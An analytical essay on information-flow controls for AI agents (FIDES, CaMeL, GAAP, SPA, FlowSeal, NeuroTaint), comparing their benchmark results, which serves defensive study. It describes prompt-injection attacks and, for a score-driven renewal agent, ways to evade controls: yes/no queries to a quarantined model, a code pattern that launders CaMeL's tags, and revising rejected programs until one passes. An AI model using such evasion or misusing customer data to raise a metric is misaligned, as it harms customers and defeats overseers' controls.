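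Data can also leave through declassification, which is a deliberate release to people whom the label excludes. Some such exception is necessary, because Alex may have a good reason to send Marco the sales figures. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program, works in this order:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the message.
2. If it is not, but every member of the channel may read the content, allow the message.
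3. Otherwise, ask the user, and name the people who would gain access.

The first rule applies no matter who is in the channel. It is meant to stop an outsider from triggering a release. An attacker can influence the agent only by getting text into its context, and that text makes the context untrusted. Costa and colleagues call this approach robust declassification and reason that releases in a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional".

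That assumption fails when the agent releases data to meet its own objective. The payment histories come from the company's billing system, so they count as trusted. Under a policy like Microsoft's, an agent that had read nothing else could send them to anyone without a check. The manager did not intend that release, even though nobody planted an instruction. If the agent also read the support transcripts, which customers partly wrote, its context would become untrusted and the controls would tighten.

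The same exception could undo the protection in Alex's inbox. If the system treated email from colleagues as trusted, the first rule would let the agent send Priya's figures to Marco. Costa and colleagues describe a stricter rule that requires both a trusted context and authorised readers. That rule would protect the figures, but it would not stop the renewal agent from using a customer's own data to set her price.

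### Rules that would catch the renewal agent

A company could add a limit on reading. In 1973, Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula described a model for protecting classified information that has two main rules: a program may not read data above its clearance, and it may not write data to a less protected place. Agent systems have mostly adopted the second rule. To apply the first, the company would set a ceiling for each task:

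A read succeeds only if label(field) ⊑ ceiling(task)

Here ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". If the ceiling for renewals is ordinary commercial data, the database can return the plan and price but not the payment history. This protects the data as well as a database view does, and the company can reuse the labels for other tasks, though someone still has to choose each task's ceiling.

Another option is to label data with the purposes it may be used for. The tracking method of Costa and colleagues works with any labels that have an order and a join, as sets of purposes do.

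| Field | Permitted purposes |
|---|---|
| Plan, renewal date and list price | Renewals, billing, support |
| Payment history | Billing |
| Disability note | Support |

If an agent reads a customer's plan and payment history, its context can be used only for billing, the one purpose both fields allow. The policy engine would then stop the agent from sending a renewal offer, even to that customer. The program that starts the task has to record its purpose, because an agent that could choose the purpose itself would have an incentive to label the renewal campaign "billing".

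The company could also treat price-setting as a sink, a tool call where data takes effect. The agent would have to set each price through one tool, which would refuse the call if the context contained a payment history or a disability note. The rule has to check the label of the context in which the model chose the price, because a price of $30 looks the same whatever data led to it. The email tool would also have to take its price from the price-setting tool, or the agent could write a different price in the message.

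Purpose labels and a price-setting sink still let the agent read the payment history, but they remove its reason to do so. After reading it, the agent could no longer send that customer an offer from the same context, so reading would lower its expected score. Good's proof no longer applies, because reading itself changes the outcome. Label creep, which hinders ordinary work, is a useful deterrent here.

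The deterrent works only if the agent knows about the rule. Otherwise it may read the payment history and then be unable to send the offer. Microsoft suggests making agents aware of labels and policies so that they can plan around blocks. This would help a careful agent avoid reading data needlessly, but it could also help an agent pursuing a score find a workaround that the labels do not cover, such as saving a note and opening it in a new session.

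### Microsoft's deployment as of June 2026

By June 2026, Microsoft had built experimental versions of this design into two products and had a way to carry labels between an agent and its tools. The first product, GitHub Copilot CLI, is a command-line coding agent. When an optional setting is on, it keeps one label for the whole context, updates it after each tool result and attaches it to each tool call. So far, it enforces rules only for selected tools on GitHub's own Model Context Protocol server.

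The second is Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft announced the feature on 20 May in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), and its documentation describes the feature as experimental. Developers can choose whether a violation blocks the call or sends it to a person for review.

The labels are sent in a metadata field that the Model Context Protocol already provides. Programs that don't support labels can still use the tools, but they ignore the labels, so protection depends on the agent program. GitHub's server attaches labels on request. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the server's label package only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces the rules.

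GitHub's labels help prevent a known attack. A stranger opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent with access to both may then copy private material into a public comment. The server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Once an agent has read both, its context is private and untrusted, and a rule stops it from posting publicly. The rule doesn't interrupt an agent that works only in private repositories.

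### The work of writing labels and policies

Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to servers that do not supply their own. For each tool on a new server, a developer has to describe the structure of the tool's output, write a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy. A company with 48 tools would therefore need up to 144 descriptions, functions and policies in total.

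Some data already includes much of the information needed to label it. An email lists its sender and recipients, so a program can work out who may read it. A customer record has no such list, so someone has to choose a label for each of the 12 columns. This is quick for columns such as plan and price. It is harder for the support transcripts, because one label for the whole column has to be strict enough for the most sensitive thing any customer has mentioned.

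Microsoft proposes two shortcuts, and neither suits the renewal campaign. One is to label everything as private if it comes from a tool that requires a login. The list price would then have the same label as the disability note, and a strict rule would hold back all 50 offers.

The other shortcut uses the descriptions that servers already publish for their tools. Microsoft suggests that a policy could always allow a tool that only reads data and does not reach outside a closed system. A customer database lookup fits that description, so the agent could open every field. This shortcut is reasonable if the main concern is where data goes next, but it cannot stop the agent from reading data it doesn't need.

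### Checking each message for confidential content

A context label blocks harmless messages along with harmful ones. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, try to avoid this with FlowSeal, a system that examines each outgoing message:

1. Before the agent starts, someone registers the sensitive records, with their owners and the people who may receive them.
2. A program outside the agent's model intercepts every tool call. When a read returns a registered record, the program notes that the agent has seen it.
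3. When the agent tries to write or share something, the program checks the destination. It always allows trusted recipients, always refuses blacklisted ones, and sends everything else to the next step.
4. A separate model receives only the protected records and the proposed message. It answers with one word, SAFE or BLOCKED.

Shim and colleagues designed FlowSeal to defend against outsiders who obtain data through requests that look like ordinary work. In one attack, the outsider gives the agent a page of true and false statements about someone's health and asks it to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the outsider can learn about the person's health from the true statements that remain. In another, the outsider asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared page.

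| Protection | Sensitive items leaked, error-deletion attack | Sensitive items leaked, shared-page attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that tells the agent to verify consent | 54.7% | 31.8% | 75.9% |
| Prompt with a strict procedure for consent and identity | 75.6% | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| FlowSeal | 2.3% | 0.5% | 72.4% |

The agent leaked more with the stricter prompt than with the simple one. The stricter prompt's procedure began only when the agent recognised a request for information, and these attacks did not look like requests. FlowSeal's program runs whenever the agent writes or shares something, however the agent interprets the task.

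The results depend heavily on the separate model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a blanket refusal, agents completed none of the harmless tasks. With a blanket approval, the shared-page attack obtained 24.9% of the sensitive items. Shim and colleagues prove that protected content cannot reach an unauthorised destination unless the separate model makes a mistake, so their guarantee is weaker than one enforced entirely by code.

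FlowSeal also prevented many releases that the owner would have approved. When owners were instructed to consent if asked, agents using FlowSeal asked for consent less often and delivered 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defences.

FlowSeal would do little about the renewal agent. Shim and colleagues assume the agent is trustworthy and place no limit on which records it reads. FlowSeal also treats the person whose data it protects as a trusted recipient from the start. An offer to the customer described in a disability note would therefore go out at the third step, before the separate model had compared it with the note.

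### Treating the model as an outside recipient

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. It describes GAAP, a system for personal assistants that protects the user's data even if the model is mistaken, hijacked or malicious. GAAP treats showing data to the model as disclosing it to the company that runs the model, which requires the user's permission. The user can therefore limit what the model reads, one item at a time.

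1. The model writes a plan in a simple programming language. It knows the names of the available data items, such as "date of birth", but not their values.
2. GAAP runs the plan and looks up the values, giving each one a label with its name.
3. Before each tool call, GAAP works out which labelled items the call could disclose and to whom. If it has no saved answer for an item and recipient, it asks the user.
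4. If the model needs to see a result before it can continue, GAAP checks for permission to show it. The labels on that result then apply to every call in the model's next plan.

GAAP also tracks choices that depend on labeled data, which explicit secrecy leaves out. Suppose the renewal agent's plan is to send offer B if the customer has missed a payment and offer A otherwise. GAAP puts the payment-history label on both emails, because the history determines which one goes out. It then asks the user for permission to disclose the history to the customer, even though neither email mentions it. If the user refuses, the resulting error message is labeled too, so the plan cannot use the refusal to pass on information.

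A disclosure log extends the tracking to outside services. If an assistant gives an airline the user's passport number and later downloads a booking confirmation, GAAP assumes that the confirmation may contain the number. Short descriptions of each tool can narrow these assumptions, for example by stating that a food-ordering service never returns the user's password. Stanley and colleagues found that writing these descriptions took minutes per server, but users or independent reviewers should check them because a server's owner may be dishonest.

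GAAP stopped all seven disclosure attacks that Stanley and colleagues tried across 20 tasks. Google's Conseca and a language model that judged every call each let five of the attacks succeed on at least one task. GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than an unprotected agent. On two larger sets of tasks, it cost 2.9 times as much to run and took 6.7 times as long, mainly because the model had to write plans for situations that never arose.

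The number of questions is a more serious obstacle. GAAP needed an average of 1.5 per task, or 3.8 when it could not reuse earlier answers. One task took 57 questions without reuse and 7 with it.

Each saved answer specifies a data item and a recipient but not a purpose. If the manager lets the model see payment histories to investigate a billing complaint, that permission also covers the next renewal campaign unless the manager allows it only once.

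### Labels that last from one request to the next

Data saved to an agent's memory loses any label that disappears with the context. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to remember the details of an invoice, which contains an attacker's bank account number. When the user asks the agent to pay the invoice on Tuesday, the account number is in the agent's own notes, with no sign of where it came from.

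Their system, SPA, stores a label with every result it saves and restores the label when a later request uses the result. For example, the renewal agent might save a list of customers with missed payments while handling a complaint. If it retrieved the list for the next campaign, the list would still have the label of the payment histories.

SPA has the model write a complete plan for each request and checks the plan before running any tool. Each step gets a label from its inputs and from the conditions that decide whether it runs:

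label(step) = label(conditions) ⊔ label(inputs)

The symbol ⊔ is the join. Every tool has a limit on how confidential its inputs may be, and SPA rejects the whole plan if any step's label exceeds the limit of the tool it calls. This check could enforce the rule about prices. Suppose the company limits the price-setting tool to ordinary commercial data, and the agent's plan sets one price for customers who have missed a payment and another for everyone else. The condition depends on the payment history, so both price-setting steps inherit the payment history's label. SPA would reject the plan before the agent fetched any payment histories.

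Unlike Microsoft's sample policy, SPA has no exception for trusted contexts, so the rule would apply even though the data came from the company's own systems. Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures from the threats SPA addresses, and they did not test it on an agent pursuing a score. But the check does not depend on why the model wrote the plan, so it should still work if the company has set the tool's limit correctly.

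Turning on SPA's label checks reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used test of agent security. In a version that split each task into several linked requests, the checks reduced completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the loss came from the integrity rule, which forbids untrusted data from influencing a consequential action. Many legitimate tasks break that rule. For example, paying an invoice means using an amount that someone outside the company wrote.

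The rule about prices needs only confidentiality labels. A company mainly concerned about overreach could keep those labels and relax the integrity rule, which might let the agent complete more tasks but would weaken the company's defence against attackers. Girrens and Wang did not measure that combination.

### Auditing what influenced an action

The systems above assume that data may have influenced everything that came after it. An auditor can instead examine the agent's log and test whether a particular piece of data did influence a particular action. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built NeuroTaint to do this after the agent has finished:

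1. It builds a graph of how data moved through the agent's tool calls and memory, including notes that the agent saved in one session and opened in another.
2. For each sink, it looks for traces of the source data in what the agent sent. It searches for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for overlapping text, and then for passages with a similar meaning.
3. If it finds no trace, it replaces the source data with neutral text, such as a message that a search found nothing. A language model then judges whether the agent would still have taken the same action.

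The third step can detect uses of data that leave no trace in an email. An auditor of the renewal campaign could mark payment histories as a source and sending offers as a sink. NeuroTaint would blank out one customer's history and estimate whether the agent would still have sent that customer offer B. If not, the history influenced the offer.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. Data from the source influenced the sink in half of the scenarios.

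| System | Scenarios flagged | Correctly flagged | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 203 | 187 | 13 |
| FIDES | 214 | 108 | 92 |

FIDES did about as well as chance in this test, where it largely treated any path from a source to a sink as evidence of influence. However, its designers built it to block risky calls, not to explain them afterwards. NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 scenarios in which the data changed the agent's action without appearing in it, which is the more useful result for metric-driven overreach.

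The agents in the main test used GPT-4.1 mini, an older and weaker model. When Cai and colleagues switched the agents to Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint detected only 54.7% of the real cases. They attribute the drop partly to the stronger model refusing the harmful action, which left nothing in the log to detect.

An audit adds about a quarter of a second per run, but it happens after customers have received their offers. The company could still use the results to correct the prices or to cancel the agent's score for the campaign. It could also improve the third step by rerunning the renewal agent several times on the altered record, instead of relying on another model's guess about what the agent would have done.

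Changing one source at a time can also miss the influence. Suppose a customer's history shows missed payments, and the customer has told the support team about losing a job. If NeuroTaint blanks out the history, the agent can still infer financial distress from the support transcript and send offer B. If it blanks out the transcript, the history leads to the same offer. Each test suggests that the removed data made no difference. To detect the influence, the auditor would have to remove both sources at once, which requires knowing in advance that they reveal the same thing.

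## Separating the model that acts from the data it handles

When the model that chooses an offer has the whole customer record in its context, it is hard to tell what influenced the choice. A company can avoid this by splitting the agent into an acting model, which chooses the tool calls without seeing the records, and a quarantined model, which reads the records but cannot call tools.

Designers introduced this split to stop prompt injection, since planted text cannot redirect a model that never reads it. The split could also keep a disability note away from the model that sets the price, but that model can still get the note's contents by querying the quarantined model, which reads the data.

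### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed connecting the two models through a controller, which is ordinary software. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

1. The controller passes the request to the acting model.
2. The acting model asks for the latest email and assigns it the name `$VAR1`.
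3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name. The acting model never receives the text.
4. The acting model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
5. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
6. The acting model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the summary appears on the user's screen.

The names work like the placeholders that masking tools use, but they hide entire results. An instruction planted in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools. The instruction can still corrupt the summary, for example by adding text that persuades the user to paste private data into a website.

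Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the acting model. Willison called the solution "pretty bad", partly because one programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the acting model would undo the protection.

The pattern protects the choice of tool calls, but not the data inside them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The acting model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address and send the document. But an attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the document goes to the attacker. *On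 the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a planted email makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply that the agent then sends.

### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, adds checks on the data. The acting model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the manager wanted each renewal offer to mention any open complaint, the program for one customer might be:

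```python
record = get_customer(31)
complaint = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Summarise any unresolved complaint",
    record.transcripts)
send_email(customer=31, body=offer + complaint)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so `complaint` has the tags of the transcripts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the call and its tags and allows or denies it. In Bob's case, a policy could allow email to known addresses and ask the user about any other address that came from the notes.

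The tags work like the labels in other information-flow systems. The larger change is that the program fixes the possible tool calls before any data arrives. The data can determine which branch runs, but it cannot add a call the program does not contain.

This separation alone defeats many attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorted 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would not contain. Only the other 47 required rules about data.

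A fixed program offers little protection if it is too general. In one test without policies, the user told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The acting model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools ran.

The split can also reduce what an outside AI company receives. Willison notes that extracting facts is easier than planning, so a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer. The renewal company could then use a powerful outside model to write the program without sending it any customer records.

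### FIDES: hiding only what would restrict the agent

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, chooses one action at a time instead of writing a complete program. It hides a tool result only when the result would make the context's label more restrictive:

1. A tool returns a result with labels on its parts.
2. FIDES compares each part's label with the context's label. If the part's label is no more restrictive, the text goes into the context. Otherwise, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the acting model only the variable's name.
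3. The acting model requests its next tool call, using variable names where it needs hidden values.
4. FIDES inserts the values, each with its own label, and checks the call against the rules before running it.
5. If the acting model needs a fact from a hidden value, it can send a question to a quarantined model. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label combines the labels of everything used to produce it.
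6. The acting model can also open a variable. Its contents then enter the context, and the context takes on the more restrictive label.

FIDES could prevent the label creep that stopped the renewal agent after one email. If it keeps each record in its own variable, the context's label does not change, and the agent can send all 50 offers.

The rules can also treat parts of a call differently. A rule for sending messages might require that the recipient come from a trusted context but allow the message text to come from the web.

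### Finding a meeting request with one bit

Sometimes the acting model has to know something about the hidden data before it can choose its next step. Suppose a user asks an agent to check the three newest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can do this in five calls:

1. Read the three emails. Their text goes into a variable.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and allow only yes or no as an answer.
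3. Open the answer. If it is no, stop.
4. If it is yes, ask the quarantined model for the date, time and participants. These go into another variable.
5. Create the event from that variable.

The acting model receives one bit of information about the emails, a yes or no. A planted instruction could change that answer or put false details in the event, but the answer is too short to pass the instruction on to the acting model.

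FIDES enforces the format while the quarantined model generates its answer, and it records the format in the answer's label. A company can then write a rule that accepts a yes or no from an untrusted source but rejects free text. An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a choice among eight categories reveals at most three bits.

### What the rules cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. The tasks take place in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. To measure security, the researchers paired each user task with every injection task in the same setting and planted the attacker's instructions in data the agent would read. To measure utility, they ran the user tasks without attacks.

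The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed with GPT-4o, averaged over five runs. The basic planner puts every tool result straight into the context.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

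With the rules enforced, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more of the tasks than the basic planner, on average across the four settings. An agent with no protection, which is the more practical comparison for a company, averaged 84%, against 50% for FIDES with rules. With o1, a stronger model, the figures were 84% and 61%.

Travel was the exception because its rules let the agent keep using many tools after reading untrusted text, as long as no confidential data leaked. The rules therefore did not hinder the basic planner, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

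Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With rules, AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was a real injection. The benchmark can, for example, count an attack as successful even though a rule blocked the tool call.

In this test, the researchers created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, and omitted the enforced answer formats because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them. The results therefore don't measure how well one-bit answers work or how hiding confidential records affects the agent's performance.

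The first omission matters for the renewal campaign because the payment histories and disability notes count as trusted. A version of FIDES configured as in the test would put both into the acting model's context. It would hide only the support transcripts, and only if the company labelled them untrusted. To hide the payment histories and disability notes, the company would also have to turn on variables for confidential data.

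### Tasks that depend on hidden data

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and final response can solve it whatever the data contains. Sending the three newest emails to a colleague is data-independent because the agent can pass them on by name. A task is data-dependent if the actions needed depend on what the data contains, as in the meeting request.

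About 43% of tasks in both banking and Slack were data-dependent, compared with 5% in workspace and 10% in travel. Several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Opening the file made the context untrusted, so the rules blocked the payment. The user's task failed, but the rules worked as intended, because an attacker could have written the file.

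An agent may also act without opening the hidden data. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The acting model could see the amounts and dates because they were trusted, while the untrusted subject line stayed hidden in a variable. The model classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the subject line.

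No rule stopped the password change, because the context was still trusted. The benchmark counted the task as a success. But if the subject line had shown that the payment was for rent, the agent would have changed the password for no reason. Hiding data can therefore lead an agent to decide with less evidence than the task requires.

Agents also guessed hidden facts from visible ones. In another banking task, the user asked for the price of a New Year's gift. A simpler planner could not read the hidden descriptions, but it noticed that only one payment was made on 1 January and reported its amount. The renewal agent could similarly guess that a customer is in financial distress from their plan and renewal date.

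Some failures were avoidable. For example, in a Slack task that already named the channel, the acting model requested a list of all channels, which made the context untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore proposes PRUDENTIA, an agent that takes the rules and the current label into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to vouch for untrusted data or approve a particular call.

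### CaMeL on newer models

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL originally completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. Later tests produced lower figures. When *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the published code and reran the whole benchmark, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (29.9%). The results are hard to compare because completion depends on the model, the rules and how researchers connect CaMeL to the benchmark.

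In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues measured CaMeL on newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, each with its own instance of CaMeL, and added an agent to coordinate them. They also used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, after removing 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written.

| Model | AgentDojo tasks without CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL | AssetOpsBench without CaMeL | AssetOpsBench with CaMeL |
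|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 20.5% |

Fable 5 refused 52 AgentDojo tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its figures cover only the other 45. Including the refusals, it completed 69.1% without CaMeL and 53.6% with it.

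Stronger models generally lost less, although Fable 5 still lost 21 points on AssetOpsBench. Most failures occurred because the acting model had committed to a program before seeing any data. In some AssetOpsBench runs, one agent could not find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for similar ones instead. The coordinating agent's program then continued without detecting the substitution. The renewal agent could likewise offer its thirty-first customer a withdrawn plan because its program had no step to check for one.

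Longer tasks make it harder to anticipate everything. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), programs for operating a desktop computer averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so their figures show only the effect of planning in advance. Garby and colleagues measured the further effect of rules on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each three times. With the rules enforced, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 each completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%), down from 66.7% and 70.8% respectively. This identical result suggests that the rules themselves set the limit, because a model cannot complete a task they prohibit, even if it writes better programs.

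Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, which completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing rules throughout. Its programs can endorse untrusted data, marking it as trustworthy for a particular use, such as paying a bill described in a file. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the attacker had replaced the contents of a file that the user told the agent to obey.

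Randori's acting model decides what to endorse before it reads any outside data, so an attacker cannot influence that decision. An agent pursuing a score might still endorse too much, but endorsement changes only how far the system trusts the data. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement leaves the confidentiality protection intact, so the agent could not use it to remove a confidentiality label from a payment history.

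The newer models also resisted AgentDojo's attacks better without any of these designs. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded against unprotected GPT-4.1 in 36.1% of cases, against Fable 5 in 1.5%, and against GPT-5.5 in none. They caution that stronger attacks in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested. Even so, a model's resistance to outsiders is not a reason for a company worried mainly about overreach to skip these controls.

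### Losing the separation between agents

The split can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. In an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents, all running CaMeL, handle a user's request to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent retrieves the records, a coordinating agent has them summarised, and a notification agent sends the message.

An attacker has planted in the database an instruction to email the records to an outside address. The instruction cannot affect the database agent or the coordinating agent, because their acting models never see the text. But the coordinating agent's program inserts the summary, which carries the instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats that request as coming from its user, so its acting model reads the instruction and adds a step to its program that sends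 the email.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool result, and data keeps its tags when it moves to another agent. Average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The extra restriction had little effect on the strongest models in most tests, but it reduced GPT-5.5's AgentDojo task completion from 73.2% to 66.0%.

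The preserved tags could also help limit overreach. If the renewal agent asked the support agent which customers sounded angry, the reply would still have the support transcripts' tags. A rule could then prevent the renewal agent from using that reply to choose an offer. Multi-CaMeL can support such rules, but the researchers did not test any.

### Asking for a prohibited fact

None of these designs removes the acting model's incentive to use the payment histories. Suppose the manager asks the agent to raise renewals and the company hides every record from the acting model. The model could write this program:

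```python
for customer in campaign:
    record = get_customer(customer)
    if ask_quarantined_model(
            "Has this customer missed a payment?",
            record, answer="yes or no"):
        send_offer_b(customer)
    else:
        send_offer_a(customer)
```

The acting model never sees a payment history or even the yes-or-no answer for any customer. But if missed payments identify the customers in distress, the expected renewal rate still rises from 55% to 67%, the same as if the model had read everything. This is because the 12-point gain depends on only one fact about each customer, which the yes-or-no answer provides.

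The acting model has to write the program that handles a record before the record arrives, so it needs a description of the record's structure. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add such descriptions to every tool. The acting model would learn from a list of all 12 fields that a payment history exists, and would know to ask for it.

In the system that Girrens and Wang built, the acting model writes the question, and the system restricts only the format of the answer. If the company removed the payment history, the acting model could still prompt the quarantined model to look for signs of money trouble in the transcripts. The quarantined model would probably answer, because its job is to respond to whatever the acting model sends, and its standing instructions are to infer connections that the data reasonably supports.

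The acting model can also send more than one query. Ten yes-or-no answers can divide customers into as many as 1,024 groups, so limiting each answer achieves little without also limiting the number of queries.

As before, a rule about who may read the data would allow these offers. The company would need a rule that no offer may depend on a payment history, and the interpreter would have to apply it to the program's conditions as well as to the text of the email.

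CaMeL does track conditions, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. Their example concerns a bank balance, and the same method would work for payment histories:

```python
good_payer = True
offer_b = True
if missed_payment:
    good_payer = False
if good_payer:
    offer_b = False
```

CaMeL updates a variable's tags only when the program changes that variable. If the customer has missed a payment, `good_payer` becomes false and gets the payment history's tags. The program then skips the last line, so `offer_b` stays true and gets no tags from the payment history. If the customer has not missed a payment, the program skips the first change, so `good_payer` keeps its original tags. `offer_b` then becomes false, again without getting tags from the payment history. In both cases, `offer_b` reveals whether the customer missed a payment, but its tags do not show that this information came from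 the payment history.

An acting model might not write such a program on its first attempt, but CaMeL lets it try again after an error, and the interpreter does not track the information each error gives the model. An agent pursuing a score could keep revising its program until a version passed. Randori avoids this by having the acting model practise in an artificial environment before the program runs on real data. Its interpreter also tracks both kinds of condition, with a machine-checked proof.

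### Limiting the questions

The company's most reliable option is to withhold the payment history from both models. If the quarantined model receives only the four fields in the database view, it cannot directly answer a question about missed payments, no matter how the acting model words it.

This is harder for support transcripts, which may contain something the task needs. The company could write a fixed list of questions, such as whether the customer has asked for large print or opted out of marketing. The acting model would choose from the list instead of writing its own questions. Each answer, however short, should keep the transcript's label so that a rule can stop the answer from affecting the price.

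The company could also inspect the program before it runs, because the acting model, unlike an ordinary agent, has to write out its query. A reviewer can check one program for all 50 customers.

CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues developed, automates this kind of inspection. It converts the program into a map of every path the program could take, then checks the map against rules before any tool runs. A company could add a rule such as:

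AG(question to quarantined model → no payment history in its input)

AG means the condition must hold at every point on every path. This rule blocks the prohibited question, so the company doesn't have to trace what the program does with the answer. CaMeLoT's existing categories describe how much to trust data, so the company would have to add a category for payment histories.

When a program fails, CaMeLoT shows the acting model a path that breaks the rule and asks for a corrected version. This helps an honest agent fix a mistake, but it also shows which version to avoid to an agent that is pursuing a score. The company should therefore keep the rejected programs and have someone compare them with the version that passes.

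A fixed list of questions also excludes some useful ones. Suppose a customer told the support team last week that they had moved abroad and wanted to cancel. If the list has no question about cancellation, the quarantined model could read that transcript and the acting model would still send the customer a renewal offer.
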